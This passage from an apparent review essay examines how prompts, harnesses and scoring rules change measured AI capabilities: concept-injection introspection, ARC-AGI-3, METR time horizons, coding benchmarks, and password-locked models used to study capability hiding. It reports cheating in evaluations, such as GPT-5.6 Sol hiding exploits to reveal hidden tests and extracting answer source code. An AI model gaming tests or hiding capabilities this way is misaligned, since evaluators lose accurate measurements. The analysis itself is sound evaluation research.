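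The results of the control about another model depended on how its prompt was written. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the low rates at early layers as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own states. But the prompt about another model was also much longer. When they wrote similarly long prompts about Qwen itself, detection at those layers was low as well, so they lost confidence in the interpretation. A shorter prompt about another model produced many more false claims, though often still fewer than the detections Qwen reported for itself. Some layers may therefore have looked trustworthy only because the control prompt was long.

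### Does naming the concept make the evidence stronger?

Lindsey's grading rule requires the model to name the right concept as well as answer "yes". Lederman and Mahowald argue that this protects less against a bias towards "yes" than it seems to. An injected vector makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, whether or not it has noticed the injection. A model could detect something unusual without knowing what it was, and then name the concept because the continuing injection steered its reply.

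The wrong answers support their argument. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had sensed which concept was injected, its mistakes should usually have resembled that concept. Correct guesses also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection barely changed at most layers, but the model mentioned the concept much less often after injections at middle and late layers.

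If they are right, requiring correct naming discards many genuine detections and adds only weak evidence for the rest. It also changes which layer looks best. In Qwen, detection peaked at layer 30, while correct naming peaked at layer 70, where the rate was only 13.9%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that some information about the content survives. After removing the injection, they asked the 32B model to choose the concept from a numbered list in random order, so a tendency to say "music" would not help it pick the right number. They read the answer at layer 62, where the information peaked for most prompts, and measured the information in bits. Guessing would give 0 bits, and perfect identification of nine concepts would give 3.17. The result was at least 0.52 bits under all 24 prompts and reached 1.66 under the best.

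This is one of the few findings that hold under every prompt in their set. Lederman and Mahowald reply that it shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them as the result of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that limit. In the 32B model, prompts that produced better detection also tended to produce better identification (a correlation of 0.68), which would fit a single underlying ability. The correlations in the larger models were not significant (0.23 for Llama and 0.19 for Qwen2.5-72B).

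### The case for a robust capability

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, argue in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that the capability is robust. They tested Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B with seven prompts and kept the injection settings fixed for each model.

| Prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Lindsey's original | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Offers another topic if the model detects nothing | Moderate detection, no false positives |
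| Claims that injections are rare and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Rewards detection but penalises naming any concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Requires a rigid answer format | Detection suppressed in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Gives hints about what an injection is like | Less detection, more false positives |
| Asks about anything unusual without mentioning injections | Less detection, more false positives |

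The results under the second and fourth prompts are useful evidence against the idea that models claim detection only as an excuse to mention the concept, because the second prompt gives them another way to mention it and the fourth penalises them for mentioning it.

The disagreement with Pearson-Vogel and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. The four prompts with consistent results all explain the injection and ask about it plainly. Detection became less reliable when prompts departed further from that pattern, such as when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether anything was unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made larger changes, such as adding long background texts and asking questions that didn't mention injections. As with the survey questions that Kamal and colleagues studied, measured stability depends on what the evaluator varies. It may also depend on the model, since neither group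 tested the other's main model.

Macar and colleagues also tested robustness in conditions they had selected for success. For Gemma3-27B, they chose the layer and strength at which it most often detected and named the concept. Detection was about 39% at the chosen strength of 4, compared with 10.8% at strength 2. They ran most of their experiments on this model because tools for analysing its internal features were openly available, but it also did best on the task among open models of similar size.

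The choice of concepts matters just as much. The researchers split their 500 concepts at a detection rate of 32%. Gemma detected the 242 concepts at or above that rate in 66.1% of trials on average, and the other 258 in 8.8%. It detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. A test of only a few concepts could therefore produce almost any detection rate, which is a particular concern for the 24-prompt experiment because it used nine hand-picked concepts.

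The absence of false positives is also less conclusive for Qwen3-235B than for Gemma. Macar and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen at layer 75. Lederman and Mahowald later restricted an experiment to layers 20 to 35 because those layers clearly separated claims about Qwen from claims about another model. Trials without an injection cannot show whether an injection at layer 75 biases Qwen towards "yes".

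For Gemma, there is better evidence against a simple bias. If concepts triggered detection only by pushing the model along a single "yes" direction, reversing an effective vector should push it away from "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of readily detected concepts and injecting the difference between their vectors, then the opposite of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered detection.

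They also identified internal features that normally promote a "no" answer and are suppressed by injections. Resetting these features to their uninjected values lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The experiment links detection to a specific mechanism instead of relying on the model's words, although it used one model and an artificial disturbance.

Post-training appears to suppress the detection of injections. Removing an internal direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. But post-training also seems necessary for reliable detection, since before it Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one.

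### Which parts of the claim survive?

The claim that some language models can detect some injected concepts holds across different prompts, models and research groups. Researchers have found detection above the false positive rate in Claude, Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and the mechanism in Gemma makes it unlikely that a general bias towards "yes" explains all of these results. Because the claim is about what is possible, searching for a favourable protocol does not invalidate it, provided that the controls apply to the protocol researchers select.

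No particular detection rate holds across protocols. The 20% rate for Opus 4.1 was measured with one kind of prompt at one layer and strength, and the 84% rate for the 32B model came from a question that the model could answer without noticing an injection. Model rankings also depend on the protocol, since one document moved Llama-3.3-70B from first to last among three models.

The evidence is weakest for introspection in the fuller sense, where a model monitors its own states and recognises what they contain. The injection itself may lead the model to produce the correct name, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say that their results do not require such monitoring. They also cite Singh and colleagues' finding that models cannot reliably tell an injection from a matched change to the input text. A general sensitivity to anything unusual could therefore explain much of the detection, and none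 of the prompt changes in these experiments rules this out.

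## Do agent benchmarks show the same dependence?

Introspection and evaluation awareness may look fragile because researchers have so much freedom to decide what counts as success. Agent tasks can test that explanation because their results are easier to check. A program passes or fails its tests, and a game records whether the player finished a level. If that explanation were right, scores on such tasks should change little when an evaluator switches scaffolds.

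### One model in two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games outside the public set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

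The two harnesses differ in what they retain between actions. The Standard harness retains only the notes Astra saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record of a game grows too long, the adapter replaces it with a summary, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had already studied these settings with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

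OpenAI looked for better settings because Sol's low score puzzled its researchers, and a developer has less reason to search after a high score. But ARC Prize's results for Astra don't depend on OpenAI's measurements, and they cover six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
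| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The 99.9% is the highest of six scores, but choosing the best effort level added little, since the lowest score with the adapter was 96.7%. The harness mattered far more, with the adapter raising the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and by 80.5 at low effort. Astra's performance therefore looks much less sensitive to reasoning effort with the adapter than in the Standard harness, partly because scores near 100% have little room to vary. ARC Prize gives only one score for each combination of harness and effort level, so some of the irregularity in the Standard column, such as the dip at low effort, could be noise.

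ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies' models because it gives every model the same minimal interface. Astra's 62.7% score supports comparisons with other models under those conditions. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do with the context management that OpenAI designed for it, and better predicts the performance customers will get if they use the same features. It doesn't show how a competitor's model would score with its own developer's features.

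OpenAI's launch page for Astra gave the 99.9% and called the benchmark saturated. Press reports then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this comparison itself. Astra leads Sol by 92.1 points in that comparison and by 54.9 points when both models use the Standard harness.

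### Three time horizons from one set of runs

The detection rule can matter even more than the scaffold. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model that solves most one-hour tasks and few ten-hour tasks has a horizon between one and ten hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

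METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct harness. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

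| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Counting cheating as failure gives Sol no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for finding the answers. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both problems, but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon this long. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

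METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Each depends on which attempts METR detected as cheating and how it scored them, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' exact wording can influence how often a model cheats, so a different protocol might have changed Sol's behavior during the runs. To judge whether Sol was dangerous, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

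### The same tasks in several scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 and METR's evaluation each cover only one developer's models, so they cannot show how much scaffold effects usually vary. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, several of them in more than one scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models were more accurate in SeeAct.

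*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used an expanded version of this leaderboard to estimate how closely one scaffold's ranking of the models would agree with another's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. The intervals are wide, especially for Online Mind2Web (0.004 to 0.577), because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds.

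Adding tasks would not solve the problem. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of Online Mind2Web's model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153. The rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with its scaffold, were already highly reliable on every benchmark (0.935 to 0.994). A leaderboard can therefore rank systems reliably and still be a poor guide to which model is better.

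Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested three models on 39 tasks from a corrected version of CORE-Bench. They ran each model in CORE-Agent, a scaffold specialised for the benchmark, in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, and in a scaffold from the model's own developer.

| Model (accuracy, %) | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
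| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4. Reasoning settings varied between some runs, but GPT-5.4's lowest and highest scores in the table were both at medium effort. Those scores differ by 43.6 points, or 17 of the 39 tasks, which is too large a gap to attribute to luck.

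The table also gives a rough estimate of how much best-of-protocol reporting would inflate each model's score. The highest score across the three scaffolds exceeds the average by 18 points for GPT-5.4, 8.5 for Opus 4.6 and 5.1 for Opus 4.5. With 39 tasks and three equally good scaffolds, independent noise alone would produce a gap of about 5 points. The choice of scaffold therefore appears to affect GPT-5.4's score but may not affect Opus 4.5's at all.

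A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds while succeeding on different tasks. Opus 4.5 reached 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues might have seen some of that disagreement even between two runs of the same scaffold.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, included such reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a single command-line tool. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in the median comparison, switching harnesses changed the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. They also tested four of the models on most of the remaining tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the data ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. By this measure, coding results were fairly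 robust to the choice of mature harness, and no harness was consistently best across models.

Scores on the public SWE-bench leaderboard vary much more. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) found that the best and worst scaffolds for a single model differed by a median of 15.6 points. The largest difference was 29.8 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across nine scaffolds. These figures don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because different teams submitted the entries at different times and with different amounts of effort. Even repeated submissions of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

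Whether the model matters more than the harness depends on which models an evaluator compares. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in two harnesses, and found that the range of average model effects was 5.2 times the range of average harness effects. Their models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the model effects vary widely. Averaging also cancels harness effects that help one model and hurt another. Among leading models, the harness can matter more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one harness on SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.5's score differed by 9.5 points between two harnesses.

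### Removing an obstacle or supplying part of the solution

A scaffold can raise a score by removing an obstacle unrelated to the capability, or by doing some of the work the test is meant to measure. Liu and Han found a clear obstacle in OpenCode, which does not continue replies cut off at the length limit. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower there than in the other two harnesses, and the deficit coincided with cut-off replies. They also cite a more extreme case from Claw-SWE-Bench, in which a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. *Doc2Harness* (2026) summarises Claw-SWE-Bench as finding that the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model (29.4). Some of this harness effect may therefore come from how well the researchers connected each harness.

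Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service test, included examples from the benchmark in its prompt, so they excluded the scaffold's results.

The ARC-AGI-3 adapter is closer to removing an obstacle. It preserves and condenses what the model has already seen and worked out, and adds no outside information about the games. A model that could not infer a game's rules would presumably gain little from keeping its failed reasoning. But the Standard harness deliberately leaves the model to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. If choosing what to remember is part of the capability, the adapter does some of the model's work. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra run code, and Astra used it to write its own maze solvers and planners.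 ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

An obstacle can also be a fair part of the test. In some CORE-Agent runs, the links to a paper's data were broken. On one task, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result and submitted the wrong number, while Opus 4.6 repaired the links and solved it. An evaluator interested only in scientific computing would want to fix the links first, but one testing how an agent copes with a badly configured computer might leave them broken.

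A model's strength only weakly predicts how a scaffold will affect its performance. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that replacing mini-SWE-agent with richer harnesses helped weaker models more than stronger ones. This could be because the harnesses supply skills that weaker models lack, or because stronger models are better at working around obstacles. The pattern also has exceptions. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, a regression on one part of the data found that one of the three scaffolds multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 for the reference model and by about 0.43 for the weaker Haiku. On another part, the same scaffold had almost no effect on the reference model.

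### What a checkable result protects against

Software tests grade every answer the same way, and other researchers can rerun them. This protects against the lenient grading that inflated some measurements of evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show how the agent passed. In early runs, Liu and Han gave agents web access, and the agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. An evaluator who compared scaffolds only by score could have chosen web access as the best protocol, and retesting it on similar tasks would have confirmed the advantage.

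Automatic checks can also reject correct work. Shi and colleagues reviewed candidate tasks that leading models rarely solved and rejected roughly a third of the hardest as broken. One benchmark, for instance, required translated code to match a fixed interface, so it failed correct programs that used different function signatures. The proportion of broken tasks is probably much lower among ordinary tasks, because choosing tasks that models fail also picks out those with faulty tests. In the original CORE-Bench Hard, Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 tasks and usable shortcuts in 20, many of which became visible only when agents were capable enough to reach them.

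### Does the type of capability determine fragility?

Fragility can differ between tasks in the same benchmark, even with the same model and harnesses. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, averaged over two runs of each. On the 445 other tasks they could score, the difference was only 1.8 points. An evaluator who used either set to label coding robust or fragile would have been wrong about the other set.

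The harness may also affect some models more than others when the task is to follow rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination. Average compliance across the models varied little between harnesses, from 87.3% to 92.1%. But Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model when a reviewer checked its work (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). The harness had no significant effect on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A test of whether harnesses affect models differently in general was suggestive but inconclusive (p = 0.07).

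An objective test does not guarantee a small spread in scores. GPT-5.4's accuracy on CORE-Bench varied by 44 points across three scaffolds, about as much as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score for detecting injected concepts varied across 24 prompts. The two ranges come from different kinds of protocol and use different scales, so comparing them does not establish which capability is more fragile. Checkable results remove one source of spread, so it is reasonable to expect coding scores to be somewhat less fragile than introspection scores, but that expectation is too weak to replace a measurement.

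The labels "fragile" and "robust" therefore apply only to a particular model, set of tasks and pool of protocols, so an evaluator has to measure the spread for each combination. A small study can easily miss it. Liu and Han estimate that an evaluator with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points between two harnesses only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

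## When is the highest score the most accurate one?

A wide spread between protocols does not show which score to believe. If one scaffold cuts off the model's replies, averaging its low score with the others makes the estimate worse. The highest score can then be the most accurate one, but only if all the measurement errors lower scores.

### One-sided and two-sided errors

In an invented example, an evaluator gives a model 100 equations and checks each answer by substituting it into the equation. The model can solve 60 of them. It solves 20 under a prompt where it gives up early, 35 in a scaffold that cuts off long replies, and 58 under a protocol with neither fault. The three scores average about 38, which is 22 points below the model's ability, while the highest is only 2 points below. No prompt can make a wrong answer satisfy an equation, so a protocol can understate the model's ability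 but not overstate it.

This kind of error is one-sided because a protocol can hide the capability but cannot produce it where it is absent. The false positive rate f in the earlier formula for the expected score, a × t + (1 − a) × f, is therefore zero under every protocol. The score becomes a × t, which cannot exceed a, the share of cases in which the capability is present. The protocol with the highest true score misses the fewest cases and comes closest to a.

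Scores can be too high as well as too low when f can be above zero, as with a probe for evaluation awareness or a grader that looks for signs of introspection. The maximum then favours lenient rules as well as sensitive ones. A low score may still be wrong, since post-training seems to suppress some models' reports of injected thoughts, but a higher score is no longer reliable evidence that it is. Averaging does not solve the problem because the upward and downward errors may not cancel, so the evaluator has to measure both.

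Even with the equations, the argument applies only to true scores. The highest observed score is still inflated by the winner's curse, so the evaluator needs many items or a fresh set. The protocol must also leave the solving to the model, because a model given a solved copy of the equation in its prompt could answer correctly without being able to solve it.

Most software tests fall between the equations and the probe. A program rarely passes them by accident, but it can pass and still be one that nobody would use. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing fixes that recent AI agents write for SWE-bench Verified. The tests' errors may therefore be nearly one-sided when the tests are used to measure whether an agent can satisfy a test suite, but clearly two-sided when they are used to measure whether it can produce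 usable code.

False failures can also distort the spread between scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared a basic ReAct loop with two scaffolds that had more structure, and a software defect crashed many of the Claude models' runs on the structured scaffolds. When the crashed runs counted as wrong answers, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 14 points on the harder questions and 13 on the easier ones. Excluding the crashed runs changed the gaps to 28 and 3 points, respectively. The defect had hidden a real advantage of the structured scaffolds on the harder questions and created most of their apparent disadvantage on the easier ones. Excluding crashed runs can also mislead, however, if they would have succeeded at a different rate from the others.

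### METR's elicitation guidelines

In the elicitation guidelines published with its example protocol for evaluating dangerous autonomous capabilities, METR (2024) argues unusually explicitly for seeking the highest score. It aims to measure what a model could plausibly do after a moderate amount of further work, rather than what the model can do exactly as it is.

The evaluator starts by giving the model suitable tools, basic training in following instructions and the best available scaffold. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, METR tells her to use the one that performs best. She then sorts the remaining failures into three types:

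- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, or an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoff failures have an easy fix for the task at hand that might do harm elsewhere. An agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, for instance, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

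She works on all three types of failure using a development suite of tasks. She must remove or work around every spurious failure and continue until she has addressed either all the major causes of failure or the five most important ones. Then she runs the test suite. If a spurious failure appears there, she may repair it and run the task again, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. She can treat tradeoff failures as spurious, or try to fix them during development and count any that remain as failures.

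| Rule | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Use the best-performing version | Raises it |
| Repair spurious failures on the test suite or count them as successes | Raises it |
| Treat tradeoff failures as spurious | Raises it |
| Do not use exclusions or reruns to lower the total | Blocks some reductions |
| Let real failures on the test suite stand | Restrains it |
| Tune on the development suite and score on the test suite | Restrains it |
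| Exclude tasks if there is specific evidence that the model memorised them | Restrains it |
| Alter and rerun tasks that are too easy to pass, under strict conditions | Restrains it slightly |

Counting a spurious failure as a success is the most generous of these rules. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 for real reasons and fails 20 because a tool broke, counting those 20 as successes gives a score of 60%. But the model solved only half of the tasks where the tool worked, so fixing the tool and rerunning the other 20 would probably give a score nearer 50%. METR acknowledges that its method may overestimate capability if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious.

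The conditions for correcting false successes are stricter. An evaluator should alter and rerun a task only if there is a clear bug or if repeating the human baseline shows that the task has become much easier. METR's reason is that someone could otherwise game the evaluation by dismissing inconvenient successes. That makes sense for dangerous capabilities, where a developer may prefer a low score. A developer advertising a model's coding skill has the opposite incentive, and the same rules would give it too much freedom to explain failures away.

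METR also lists warning signs. A development score well above the test score may mean the evaluator has overfitted the agent to the development tasks. Some success on very hard tasks suggests lucky guesses, and scores that vary widely across runs of one task can point to luck, crashes or ambiguous instructions. Poor results on easy tasks suggest weak elicitation. METR suggests checking for overfitting by running a less tuned agent to see whether the tuning has reduced test performance, so even this check guards partly against a score that is too low.

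METR called the guidelines "informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It had not confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are distinct or that they respond to fixes as expected. METR labelled the wider collection version 0.1 and promised explicit versioning, but no revised guidelines appear in its *Updates* or *Notes*, which both run to November 2026.

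METR's practice has become more balanced than the guidelines. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it published a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It had changed 14 apparent successes to failures after finding that the model had cheated; counting them as successes would have given about 3 hours 48 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks would have raised the published figure to 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR kept them in the headline estimate. It called removing them "a highly biased procedure" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs, and a search limited to failures can find reasons to raise the score but none to lower it.

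The same report includes an extreme best-of calculation. METR took the best agent's result on each task, which produced a horizon of about 10 hours. It used this figure to estimate the longest horizon its tasks could measure, and warned that the figure was biased upward because it favored the luckiest agent on each task and might include cheating. Even when every protocol understates ability, picking the best agent separately for each task can overstate what any single agent could do, because the lucky results add up.

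Specialised scaffolds do not necessarily raise the score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two coding scaffolds, each optimised for its developer's own models, with METR's general-purpose defaults. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat the default for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat the default for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR had first examined tasks on which the specialised scaffolds did much worse, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. It re-scored those answers and searched all the runs for cheating.

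The UK AI Security Institute's elicitation checklist also addresses both concerns. It covers finding and fixing "egregious failures", which tends to raise scores, and avoiding data leakage, which prevents false successes. It also includes reporting both negative and positive results.

### Models trained to hide a capability

METR suggests testing an elicitation procedure on a password-locked model. Developers train such a model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluator can measure the hidden ability by using the password, then check how much of it her procedure recovers without the password. She knows the ability is there, which removes the usual uncertainty about low scores.

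Researchers have run this kind of experiment with two types of lock, an ordinary password lock and one that used additional training to make the ability harder to recover. The hidden abilities were writing programs and answering multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction. The researchers then tried to recover these abilities without the password, using several general techniques: showing the model worked examples, starting its reply for it, steering its activations, and training it further.

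| Technique | Recovery of the hidden ability |
|---|---|
| Further training (fine-tuning) | Best overall, and the only approach that recovered programming from the harder lock |
| Worked examples or starting the reply | Moderately successful; recovered multiple-choice performance from both locks |
| Steering activations | Ineffective |

Combining techniques generally helped. On multiple-choice questions, many techniques recovered the ability from the ordinary lock, and combinations still worked fairly well on the harder one. An evaluator who used only prompts on the harder-locked programming model would have seen low scores from every technique. She might have taken that agreement as strong evidence that the model lacked the ability, when none of her protocols was adequate. For these models the highest score is the most accurate, though it can still be too low.

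Further training is the strongest technique, but it is also the most likely to break the condition for trusting the maximum, because it can teach a model something new, especially if the training examples resemble the test. The score with the password helps to detect this, since recovery should not take the model far above it. An ordinary model has no password score, but an evaluator could give the same training to a similar model that is known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill rather than revealing it.

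The experiments also rely on models that researchers trained to hide their capabilities. Concealment installed in one round of training may be easier or harder to undo than a habit that a model acquired by other means. The ranking of techniques is therefore more useful for showing the risk of relying on prompts alone than for predicting how much capability any technique will recover from another model.

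### Fragility caused by the scoring rule

A detection rule can pick up a model's ability under some prompts and miss it under others, even when the ability stays the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier research. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and compared conventional automatic scoring with scoring by a grading model that was given the correct answer.

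The largest reported change was for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. With conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, about what guessing would achieve with four options, to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the grading model, the average was about 90% and the standard deviation only 0.5 points. The highest conventional score was therefore close to Gemma's graded accuracy, and an average of the conventional scores would have been too low.

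The conventional method for multiple-choice questions takes the listed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, without letting the model write a reply. A model that would naturally begin with "The correct answer is" may give little probability to a bare letter, so small differences in probability between unlikely letters decide the result. Changing the template then changes how well the method reads the model's choice, even if the choice stays the same, so t changes in the formula but a does not.

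Model rankings also became more stable. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so better scoring did not remove all the disagreement. These correlations are coarse because there are only four models to rank.

For multiple-choice questions, the grading model scored full replies, while the conventional method used probabilities without a reply, so the improvement may come from letting the tested model write and not from the grader. The results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, support that interpretation. There the conventional method applied a carefully designed rule that recognised equivalent expressions in written answers, and it was about as stable as the grading model (rank correlations of 0.96 for both).

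Hua and colleagues also had people mark the replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the 12 replies were either all correct or all wrong. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but only 52% for GPQA Diamond. The choice of template therefore changed whether many individual answers were correct, although the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

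Replacing a rigid rule with a grading model does not always make a capability look more robust. Nayan and colleagues found far more framing effects with a grading model than with a keyword rule, and Heidari and colleagues' loose grader seems to have counted many false positives. Hua and colleagues' grader's task was easier because it could compare each reply with a known answer. Without one, a more flexible grader may both correct false failures and add false successes.

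### Estimating each model's ceiling

Even with sound scoring, a fixed prompt can lower some models' scores more than others'. In *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend estimating each model's ceiling, the best performance it can reach through changes to the prompt alone. They tested four models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a collection with a public leaderboard, and compared HELM's usual fixed prompt with a reformatted version, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and two automatic searches for better examples or instructions.

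The three methods that asked for reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 4 points over the fixed prompt. This figure averages the methods instead of taking the best, so selection did not inflate it. The gain was about 5 points for the three models that do not reason by default and 2 points for o3 Mini, which does. The fixed-prompt comparison was therefore between one model that worked through each problem and three that mostly answered immediately. The average gap between o3 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 6 points under the fixed prompt to 3 points when measured by ceilings.

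The order of two models changed on three of the seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model (accuracy, %) | Fixed prompt | Prompt asking for reasoning | Highest of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 79.7 | 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini | 77.1 | 76.2 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 81.1 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0 | 83.1 | 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
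| MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini | 34.0 | 34.2 | 34.7 |

The new lead is clearly larger than the margins of error only on GSM8K. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, Claude's 14-point gain, which brought it about level with o3 Mini, matters more than its 0.6-point lead.

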